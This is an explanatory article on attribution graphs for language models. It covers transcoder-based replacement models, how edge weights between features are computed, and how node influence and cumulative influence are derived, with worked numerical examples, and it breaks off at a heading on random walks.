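# Node influence and cumulative influence in attribution graphs: how the scores are computed, where they mislead, and how they are tested

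## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph maps how a language model computes a single prediction, the next word after a given prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, interpretable components inside the model (called *features*) and the candidate next words. Each edge has a number that measures how much one node contributes directly to another. Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks' behaviour by studying their internal workings.

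A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, which is too many to read. Researchers therefore rank the nodes by *node influence*, a score that sums the strength of all paths from a node to the output. They then cut the ranking at a chosen value of *cumulative influence*, the share of all influence held by a node and the nodes ranked above it. Researchers don't see the nodes below the cut, so the two scores largely determine which explanation of the model they reach. How well the scores suit that purpose depends on what the graph describes, which is a rewritten copy of the model that researchers build anew for every prompt.

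### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and uses these vectors to compute a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into each token's probability of coming next.

The layers, often a few dozen, come in between. Each token position has its own vector, the *residual stream*, which begins as the embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so a late layer can use what any earlier layer added.

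A layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions (the attention pattern) and uses them to bring over a transformed mix of the vectors at those positions. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to produce its output. The numbers between the two matrices are the model's neurons. Before either part reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size.

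Attribution is easy in a linear model, because each input contributes its value times a weight and the contributions add up. Attention patterns, normalisation and the MLP activation function make a language model nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on the other inputs. The method behind attribution graphs holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed and replaces the MLPs with components that are easier to analyse.

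### Features in place of neurons

Neurons are hard to use as nodes in such a graph, even though the model already has them, because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, also point out that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is actively firing.

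Sparse dictionaries are the standard remedy. A sparse dictionary is a small auxiliary network that takes a vector $h$ from one place in the model and tries to reconstruct a vector at a target location:

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{enc}$ is the direction the feature reads, the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it writes, and the function $f$ sets weak activations to zero. $z$ is much longer than $h$, often by a factor of 32 or more, but training pushes nearly all its entries to zero on any given token. Because few features are active at a time, each one may represent something specific.

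A researcher, or another language model, interprets a feature by reading the texts on which it activates most strongly, looking at the output tokens it promotes, and writing a label. The label can be wrong even in simple cases. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature they took to mean "the sum ends in 5". It actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They had based their label on the text that followed the feature's activations in the examples.

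The case against neurons has also weakened. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public dictionaries of the kind that attribution graphs use, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, around half or more of all feature activations typically came from features that closely copied a single neuron, both in what they read and in what they wrote. The researchers also trained a dictionary of one million features twice, from different random starting points. Only about 22,000 features from one run reappeared in the other, and roughly half of these stable features were neuron copies.

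Learned features still outperformed neurons on fine-grained concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best learned feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were also interpretable only at their strongest activations. A feature in an attribution graph is therefore a useful unit of description, but many features may depend as much on the training run that produced them as on the model.

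### Transcoders, per-layer and cross-layer

The best-known sparse dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs its own input, so it breaks up what the model represents at one point but doesn't show how the model computed it. A *transcoder* takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, which makes it suitable for tracing the model's computation. With the transcoder in place, the nonlinearity is inside individual features, at the threshold that turns each one on or off. If attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, the path from one feature's output to the next feature's input is linear.

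A *per-layer transcoder* belongs to one layer. It reads the residual stream there and reconstructs the output of that layer's MLP. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), a feature still reads at one layer, but it writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate set of output weights for each. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the two reconstructions of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ are

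$$\hat{y}^{\ell}_{\text{per-layer}} = W_{dec}^{\ell}a^{\ell}, \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'}$$

leaving out constant terms. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are designed to span layers because models represent the same information at multiple layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path in which one Copenhagen feature activates the next. The CLT graph collapses all of these into features at layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer links that a missing feature could break.

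They may also be wrong. In the same Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model does this, the CLT graph hides it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in two public CLTs that the more a feature relied on its cross-layer outputs, the less it resembled any neuron of the underlying model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They read this preliminary evidence as a sign that the cross-layer connections do not follow the original computation. A CLT also needs more output weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, by a factor of about half the number of layers.

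### The replacement model

A *replacement model* is the original model with transcoder features in place of all its MLPs and attention running as usual. Like the original, it takes text and predicts tokens, so we can measure how often the two predict the same token.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this in March 2025 on an 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT, of 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The rate rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders.

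The researchers measured that figure on random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, on which a match is presumably more common, so the rate on running text may well be higher. It also removes tokens that the original model got wrong, and how that affects the rate is harder to guess.

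Half is still low given how well the CLT reconstructs individual layers, with an average error of about 11.5% and 88 active features per token. The errors compound because the first layers produce a slightly wrong vector, so later features receive inputs unlike those they were trained on and add errors of their own. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

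### The local replacement model

A model that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one of them. The remedy is to repair it for the prompt at hand. The *local replacement model* starts from the replacement model and makes two changes, both with values from a run of the original on that prompt:

- It freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values they had in the original run.
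- At every layer and token position it adds an error term, the difference $e = y - \hat{y}$ between what the MLP really put out and what the features reconstructed.

With these repairs, all residual stream activations and all outputs match the original model's exactly. The embeddings and frozen attention patterns are the same as in the original, so the first MLP position receives the same input. The features there activate as they did when the researcher measured the error, so adding the error to the reconstruction gives $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$. The next layer therefore also starts from the same vector as in the original, and so on up to the logits.

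The agreement proves little about the quality of the features, because the same derivation holds however poor they are. If a transcoder's features reconstructed nothing, the match would still be exact, because the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs. Two transcoders with quite different features would also both match exactly, each with its own error terms, but would lead to different explanations of how the model produced its answer.

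If the local replacement model uses different mechanisms from the original model, the difference shows only when something changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder features reconstruct 8, so the error term is 2. If a researcher then alters an earlier feature, the real MLP's output might fall to 4 while the features' reconstruction falls to 7. The error term is constant, so the local replacement model's total is 9. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They also perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph therefore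 gives researchers hypotheses about the original model, which they have to test with experiments on that model.

### What the graph contains

The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | one token of the prompt | no | yes |
| Feature | one active feature at one token position | yes | yes |
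| Error | the part of an MLP output, at one layer and position, that the features fail to reconstruct | no | yes |
| Logit | one candidate for the next token | yes | no |

A feature gets one node for each token position where it is active. Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active features at around a hundred per position, so the graphs grow quickly with prompt length. There are few logit nodes by comparison. The software of Hanna and colleagues includes only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, up to ten.

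An edge is a linear contribution, positive or negative, from one node to another that does not pass through any other feature. The edges into a feature node add up to the feature's input before its threshold is applied. Effects that run through other features appear as paths of several edges. Error nodes feed into other nodes, but the graph does not show where their own content comes from.

### An example: "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of"

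The 18-layer model completes this prompt with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, two main paths lead to this answer.

One route starts at the tokens "plays" and "sport". They activate features related to sport, which activate features that make the model name a sport. This route does not depend on who Michael Jordan is, and it raises the logits for basketball, football and other sports alike.

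The first route narrows the answer to a sport, and the other, which starts at the name, picks the sport. At the position of "Jordan", some features respond to "Michael", one in layer 1 already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", and others respond to other celebrities as well. A few are plainly polysemantic, including one that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Together, these features activate basketball features, which directly raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

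Features for the name and for the phrase "sport of" also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit. Attention carries a feature's output to the last position, and the output reaches the logit without activating any other feature.

To check this account, the researchers ablated groups of features by setting their activations to zero. Ablating either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small one on the other group, as expected if the routes run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the name route also had a large effect.

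The boxes in this diagram are *supernodes*, groups of features that the researchers put together by hand because the features seemed to do the same job on this prompt. The researchers also left out most of the graph, including the error nodes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows information moving from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt but not why the model attended to "Jordan".

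### Where the method comes from

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced circuit tracing through transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders, and used them to study how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic kept the core logic of this approach but extended it to cross-layer transcoders. They also added error nodes, pruning based on the whole graph, and an interactive display. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

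Anthropic's models and transcoders are not public, so the method spread through open substitutes. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library computes, prunes and displays graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and lets users change features and rerun the model. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, offers the same for two small models without programming. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported that users had made over 7,000 graphs on the site.

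More transcoders are also available now. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released transcoders for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders remain rarer, and the release includes them only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

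### Do newer transcoders replace the model better?

Newer figures that are directly comparable to the 50% figure are hard to find. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives about 50%, and reports on newer public transcoders tend to use other measures. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained CLTs for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They report that the features explain 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs and reach a replacement score of about 0.8, which means that about 80% of the end-to-end influence on the output starts at input tokens rather than error nodes.

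That figure isn't comparable to the 50% match rate. The replacement score comes from the local replacement model, in which every layer receives corrected input, while the match rate comes from the full replacement model, in which errors carry into later layers. Improving the full replacement model can even lower the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

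Shabalin and Piotrowski give a reason to doubt that the newer public transcoders are close to the best achievable. They built replacement models using only the most active neurons in each layer, around 50 in the standard setting, plus a trained linear correction. The neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, but the resulting models' predictions were closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, across the models they tested. The comparison is somewhat favorable to the neurons, because the correction was trained directly to lower KL divergence and transcoders usually are not. Even so, it suggests that part of what transcoders learn to reconstruct makes little difference to the model's predictions.

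## How is one feature's contribution to another computed?

A feature affects a later feature by adding a vector to the residual stream, which the later feature's encoder reads. The edge weight between them measures how much of the later feature's input comes from that vector. It equals the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a second number, which depends on the direction the earlier feature writes, the direction the later feature reads, and how the frozen model transforms the signal in between.

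### Features at the same token position

In per-layer transcoders, a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$ adds $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. A target feature $t$ at the same token position in a later layer has encoder vector $e_t$. The target's *pre-activation* $h_t$, its value before the threshold is applied, is the dot product of $e_t$ with the residual stream.

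The stream is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote to it, and the dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. The source's part of $h_t$ is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Dunefsky and colleagues derived this formula and pointed out that the activation changes with the prompt, while the dot product depends only on the trained transcoders. With sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, the factor in place of the dot product would also change with the prompt, because the signal would have to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity.

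The same calculation works for token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues used it to interpret one GPT-2 small feature without looking at any text on which the feature fires. They computed the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

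The dot product alone is a poor guide to whether one feature affects another on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their graphs of addition prompts and computed the weights between these and other features. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They suspect interference, in which unrelated features overlap because they share a limited number of dimensions. Multiplying by the source feature's activation removes such a connection from the graph whenever the source is inactive.

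Normalisation adds one more factor, because the target reads the residual stream after division by the frozen denominator. If the denominator is 4, every contribution to the target is a quarter of what the formula above gives. The denominator differs between prompts, so the second factor varies slightly between them, but the denominator scales all inputs to a given target equally.

### Contributions from earlier positions

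A source at an earlier position can affect the target only through one or more attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector at the source's position by a fixed output-value (OV) matrix $W_{OV}$, then scales the result by its attention weight $\alpha$ for that position.

With $\alpha$ frozen, the head only multiplies by constants, and the source's contribution through it is $a_s\,\alpha\,(e_t \cdot W_{OV}d_s)$.

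Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and two heads connect it to the target. The first has an attention weight of 0.5 and a decoder-to-encoder product $e_t \cdot W_{OV}d_s$ of 3. The second has an attention weight of 0.1 and a product of −4. The edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = 2\,(0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-4)) = 2\,(1.5 - 0.4) = 2.2$$

The second head has the larger product, but it contributes little to the edge because it barely attends to the source's position. If its attention weight were 0.5 on another prompt, the edge would be $2(1.5 - 2) = -1$, and the source would suppress the target instead of exciting it. An edge between positions therefore describes how two features interact on one prompt, and they can interact differently on another.

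### The general formula

With several layers between source and target, the signal can pass through a chain of heads. A feature from a cross-layer transcoder also writes to several layers, with a different vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$. The formula that Ameisen and colleagues use covers all of these cases:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

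Ameisen and colleagues write each term in transposed form, which gives the same number. The source is in layer $\ell_s$ and the target in layer $\ell_t$. The sum stops before $\ell_t$ because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. For a per-layer transcoder, only the term for $\ell_s$ remains. They call $w_{s \to t}$ a *virtual weight* because it works like a weight between two neurons, though the model doesn't store it as a parameter.

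The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}$ is a matrix of derivatives. It gives the change in each entry of the residual stream at the target's layer and position for a small change in each entry at the source's. The triangle stands for stop-gradients, which treat a quantity as constant when derivatives are computed. Ameisen and colleagues apply them to the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. Without the stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the derivative would also include effects that run through other features, and the edge would no longer measure a direct contribution. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), including a Jacobian makes the attributions more reliable than using the product of decoder and encoder vectors alone.

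The Jacobian is a sum over all paths $p$ that lead from the source's location to the target's:

$$J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell} = \sum_{p} \pi_p$$

At each layer between the two features, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through one attention head, which multiplies the vector by $\alpha W_{OV}$. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of the matrices for these steps and includes the frozen normalisation factors.

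If the source and target are at the same position, one path stays in the residual stream and contributes the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$. The other paths go through attention heads that attend from that position to itself. If the target is at a later position, every path includes at least one head that carries the signal forward.

The number of paths grows quickly. In a model with eight heads per layer, 1,944 paths connect the output of a layer-3 feature to the input of a layer-6 feature one token later. The edge weight is only the sum of their contributions, so large positive and negative contributions can cancel and leave it close to zero. A researcher also can't tell from the edge which head carried the signal or, with a cross-layer transcoder, which of the source feature's output layers it came from.

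### Adding up a feature's inputs

Since all the contributions are linear, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Token embeddings and error terms have no activation. They enter the sum as whole vectors, with $a_s = 1$.

Ameisen and colleagues print this sum without $a_s$, as $h_t = \sum_s w_{s \to t}$. This looks like a slip, because they define the edge weight as $a_s w_{s \to t}$ and describe a feature's activity as the sum of its input edges. The printed version holds only for embeddings and error terms. In the two-head example, it would give the source a contribution of 1.1 instead of 2.2.

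The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* checks the version with activations numerically in a toy model with 8 layers and 96 features per layer. The sum matched every pre-activation to within about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The model has no attention, so the check covers only contributions along the residual stream.

The constant $b_t$ comes from biases, which are fixed numbers that a model adds regardless of its input. Ameisen and colleagues write their encoder without a bias, but the transcoders in the circuit-tracer library have one in the encoder and another in the decoder. The encoder bias shifts the target's pre-activation directly. The decoder bias is a vector that each transcoder adds to its output, and it reaches later features along the same paths as everything else. The reconstruction already includes the decoder bias, so it isn't part of the error term.

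None of the four node types in an attribution graph represents a bias. Dunefsky and colleagues treat constant bias vectors as nodes without inputs, and a node's incoming edges sum to its value only if these bias nodes are included. A feature with an encoder bias of −5, for example, needs 5 units of input to bring its pre-activation up to zero. The edge weights are still correct, but the graph doesn't show the −5, so a feature with strong incoming edges may be only just active.

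They are also correct only for the pre-activation, because the threshold is applied afterwards. Suppose the target in the two-head example also receives 1.5 from a token embedding, −0.7 from another feature and 0.4 from an error node, and has a bias of −0.4. Its pre-activation is then 3.0. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 3.0. Without the source, the pre-activation would be 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation would be 0. Removing the source would therefore lower the target's activation by 3.0, although the edge between them is only 2.2.

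### One backward pass per target

Computing each edge separately would mean tracing millions of pairs of nodes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives when a model is trained, finds all edges into one target at once. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the attention patterns, normalisation denominators, feature activations and error terms.
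2. Choose a target feature and insert its encoder vector as the gradient at the point where the feature reads the stream.
3. Propagate this gradient backwards through the frozen model. The residual connections pass it back unchanged, and the attention heads send transformed copies to earlier positions.
4. At each earlier layer and position, take the dot product of the gradient with the vector that each source wrote there. For a feature, this vector is its activation times its decoder vector. For an embedding or error node, it is the embedding or the error itself.

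The gradient at any location in the residual stream shows which direction of change there would raise the target's pre-activation, and by how much. With a cross-layer transcoder, the dot products are summed over all the layers a source writes to.

For an output token, the procedure starts from that token's unembedding vector, which converts the final residual stream into the token's logit. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract from it the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. This removes contributions that raise all logits by the same amount and so leave the probabilities unchanged.

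Multiplying an input by its gradient is an old way of estimating contributions in neural networks. In an ordinary network the result is approximate, because the gradient varies with the input. When the nonlinearities are frozen and the other features are held fixed, the target's pre-activation is a linear function of the source's activation, so the gradient is constant and the result is exact for changes of any size.

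The procedure needs one backward pass for each target, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of active features. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per position needs about 2,000 passes, which together yield roughly a million possible edges between features. Longer prompts have more active features, and each pass covers more positions, so the total computation grows faster than prompt length.

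Hanna and colleagues contrast this method with earlier work that ablated features one at a time. They consider that approach computationally demanding even for small models because it takes one forward pass per feature. A full attribution graph needs about as many passes, but each backward pass separates the direct contributions of all sources to a target, while an ablation measures only one feature's total effect on the output. Researchers can also start at the output and stop before they have covered every feature.

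For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges into only some of the features. They first compute the edges into the logits, then estimate which features most influence the output and compute the edges into those. They repeat this until they reach a set number of features, and in the meantime treat features without computed inputs like error nodes. Their estimate of a feature's influence includes only paths through nodes they have already processed, so it can rise as the search continues. The search could therefore miss a feature that acts through many weak intermediate features.

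The circuit-tracer library stops at 7,500 features by default and runs the backward passes in batches of 256. Hanna and Ameisen consider the remaining features unlikely to be important. They report that runs with this limit take from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

### What is exact and what is frozen

Within the local replacement model, an edge weight is the exact direct contribution of one node to another, because the calculation holds fixed four quantities that could change in the original model if the source node changed.

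| Constant | What the edge weight leaves out |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns | the source's effect on where later heads attend |
| Normalisation denominators | its effect on the scale at which later layers read the stream |
| Error terms | its effect on the parts of MLP outputs that the features fail to reconstruct |
| Other features' activations | its effect through other features, which appears in the graph as paths of several edges |

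Dunefsky and colleagues justify freezing attention patterns by arguing that what a head moves is informative even without explaining why it attends where it does. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also traces contributions backwards through a linear graph, but then attributes the important attention scores to features in a separate step.

The toy model in *One Nonlinearity Left* gives some idea of how much two of these simplifications matter. The paper reverses the sign of one layer-1 feature's activation and compares the resulting changes in later pre-activations with the graph's predictions. One layer later, the prediction was exact with frozen normalisation and had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the true change with live normalisation. Two layers later, the similarities were 0.81 (frozen) and 0.80 (live), and after six layers they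 were 0.52 and 0.48.

Freezing the normalisation therefore added very little error in this toy model. Most of the error came from features that crossed their thresholds, about 20 of the 96 in each layer. A trained language model may have fewer features so close to their thresholds. The toy model also has no attention or error terms, so it can't be used to measure how much error freezing them would add.

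A feature's effects through other features can matter more than its direct effects. Hanna and Ameisen found this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", for which Qwen-3 models have features for the planned word "accountant" that help them choose "an" over "a". Ablating such features made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, but the same ablation did much less harm when the researchers froze all other features so that only direct effects remained. Much of the planning features' effect evidently runs through intermediate features, such as those that promote "a" or "an", and the direct edge from a planning feature to the output doesn't include that part.

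## How is a node's influence on the output computed?

Node influence counts every path from a feature to the logits, including the paths through other features that an edge weight leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it from the finished graph with a few matrix operations, without running the model again.

A graph with five nodes is large enough to show each step. It has a token embedding T, an error node E, two features F1 and F2, and one output logit L. Three of the nodes have inputs:

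| Node | Inputs (edge weights) | Total without signs | Inputs as shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | T 4, E 1 | 5 | T 0.8, E 0.2 |
| F2 | F1 3, E −1 | 4 | F1 0.75, E 0.25 |
| L | F1 1, F2 2, T −1 | 4 | F1 0.25, F2 0.5, T 0.25 |

### From edge weights to shares

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight before adding up paths, so the −1 from E to F2 becomes 1 and no score can be negative. A node that lowers a logit therefore counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount, which is one reason the ranking can differ from the features' real effects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead defines influence in its glossary as a signed contribution and takes absolute values only when ranking the features.

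They then divide each weight by the total of all weights into the same target. The result is the *normalised adjacency matrix* $A$, which has a row for each target and a column for each source:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}$$

$A_{s \to t}$ on the right is the edge weight from before, and $A_{ts}$ on the left is the source's share of the target's inputs. T supplies 4 of the 5 units that reach F1, so its share is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if T supplied 400 units and E supplied 100. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

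The order of the two operations matters because, with the signs left in, the inputs of F2 would add up to 2 and F1's share would be 1.5. If a node's positive and negative inputs nearly cancelled, the shares would be very large.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. For the path T→F1→F2→L, this is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3, a fraction of L's total input. Multiplying the raw edge weights instead would give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, which is too large because L receives only 2 from F2.

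In one special case this fraction is exact. Suppose that all edge weights are positive and that there are no biases. The inputs of an active feature $f$ then add up to its activation $a_f$, and the strength of a path from a source $s$ through $f$ to a logit with value $h_L$ is

$$A_{fs}\,A_{Lf} = \frac{a_s w_{s \to f}}{a_f} \cdot \frac{a_f w_{f \to L}}{h_L} = \frac{a_s\,w_{s \to f}\,w_{f \to L}}{h_L}$$

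The activation $a_f$ cancels, leaving the part of the logit that comes from $s$ through $f$, divided by the whole logit. In real graphs, negative weights and biases break the cancellation because the absolute values of a feature's inputs no longer add up to its activation. Path strength then only approximates what a path contributes.

### Adding up the paths

With the nodes in the order T, E, F1, F2, L, the matrix for the example is

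$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its entries are the strengths of all one-step paths. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the two-step paths. E, for example, can reach L in two steps through F1, with strength 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or through F2, with strength 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the entry of $A^2$ for E and L is 0.175. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, a method that uses attribution graphs to edit facts in language models, compare this to the chain rule for derivatives, which also sums over everything that lies between two variables. $A^3$ contains the three-step paths, and so on. The *influence matrix* $B$ is the sum over all lengths:

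$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The closed form follows from multiplying out

$$(I + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^k)(I - A) = I - A^{k+1}$$

If $A^{k+1}$ is zero, the first bracket is the inverse of $I - A$. This inverse includes the term $I$, which represents the path of length zero from each node to itself, so the formula for $B$ subtracts $I$.

$A^{k+1}$ becomes zero for large enough $k$ because the graph has no cycles. A feature's output reaches only features that read the residual stream at later layers, so no path can return to its starting point. In a model with $n$ MLP layers, the longest possible path goes from an embedding through one feature per layer to a logit, which takes $n + 1$ edges. Every higher power of $A$ is therefore zero, which makes $A$ nilpotent. *One Nonlinearity Left* confirms this numerically for a toy graph with 8 layers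 and 306 active nodes, in which $A^8$ was the first power to be zero.

Liu and colleagues prove the formula for matrices with a norm below 1, a common condition for such a series to converge. They don't rescale the rows of their matrix. The rescaled matrix fails this condition if the norm is the largest row sum, because the row of every node with inputs sums to 1. The formula still holds because the matrix is nilpotent, so the series has finitely many nonzero terms. Liu and colleagues also rely on nilpotency when they describe their implementation.

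In the example, the longest path has three edges, so $B = A + A^2 + A^3$. Its row for L contains the influence of each node on the output:

| Path length | T | E | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| **Influence** | **0.75** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **0.5** |

F2 has the strongest direct edge to L but ranks behind F1, because F1 also supplies most of F2's input. T ranks first, mainly because of what it contributes through F1.

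Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values in their pseudocode, but they mention setting all negative weights to zero as an alternative. In this small graph, that removes the edges from E to F2 and from T to L, so every path to the output goes through F1. The scores become 1 for F1, 0.8 for T, 0.67 for F2 and 0.2 for E, which moves the token T from first place to second.

A program can rank the nodes without computing all of $B$. It starts with the logit's row of $A$, multiplies it by $A$ repeatedly until only zeros are left, and adds up the results. Each line of the table above is one round of this calculation. For a graph with thousands of nodes, this takes much less computation than inverting a matrix.

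### Several output tokens

Most graphs contain more than one logit. Ameisen and colleagues average the logits' rows of $B$ and weight each row by the probability $p_o$ that the model assigns to the token:

$$\text{influence}(n) = \sum_o p_o B_{on}$$

Suppose the model gives L a probability of 60% and a second token 30%, and F2 has an influence of 0.5 on L and 0.1 on the second token. F2's score is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33. The two probabilities sum to 0.9 because the graph leaves out unlikely tokens. Dividing by 0.9 would give a weighted average of about 0.37, but it would scale every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

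The average mixes the explanations of several tokens. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, needed to keep them separate to compare a model's graphs before and after an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They started from a single logit with a weight of 1, "Paris" in the original model and "Rome" in the edited one. A node's influence is then its share of the attribution for that answer, and a researcher can compare it across the two graphs. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues also accepts other starting points, such as the difference between two logits, which is useful for studying why a model preferred one answer to another.

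The published pseudocode contains a mistake at this step. Ameisen and colleagues describe averaging rows of $B$, which is $w^{\top}B$, where $w$ contains the token probabilities for the logit nodes and is zero for all other nodes. The pseudocode computes $Bw$ instead, although rows are labeled as targets and columns as sources in a comment. With that indexing, $Bw$ measures the influence of the logits on the other nodes. Logits have no outgoing edges, so every node would score zero, and normalizing by the sum of all scores would divide zero by zero.

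The program that Ameisen and colleagues ran must have differed from the printed pseudocode, because their published graphs contain dozens or hundreds of ranked nodes. The order $Bw$ is correct if rows stand for sources and columns for targets. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models, indexes its matrix that way and scales the columns instead of the rows to sum to 1. Anyone who implements the pseudocode has to use that convention throughout or put the weights on the left, and the function that prunes edges needs the same correction.

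### Influence as a random walk

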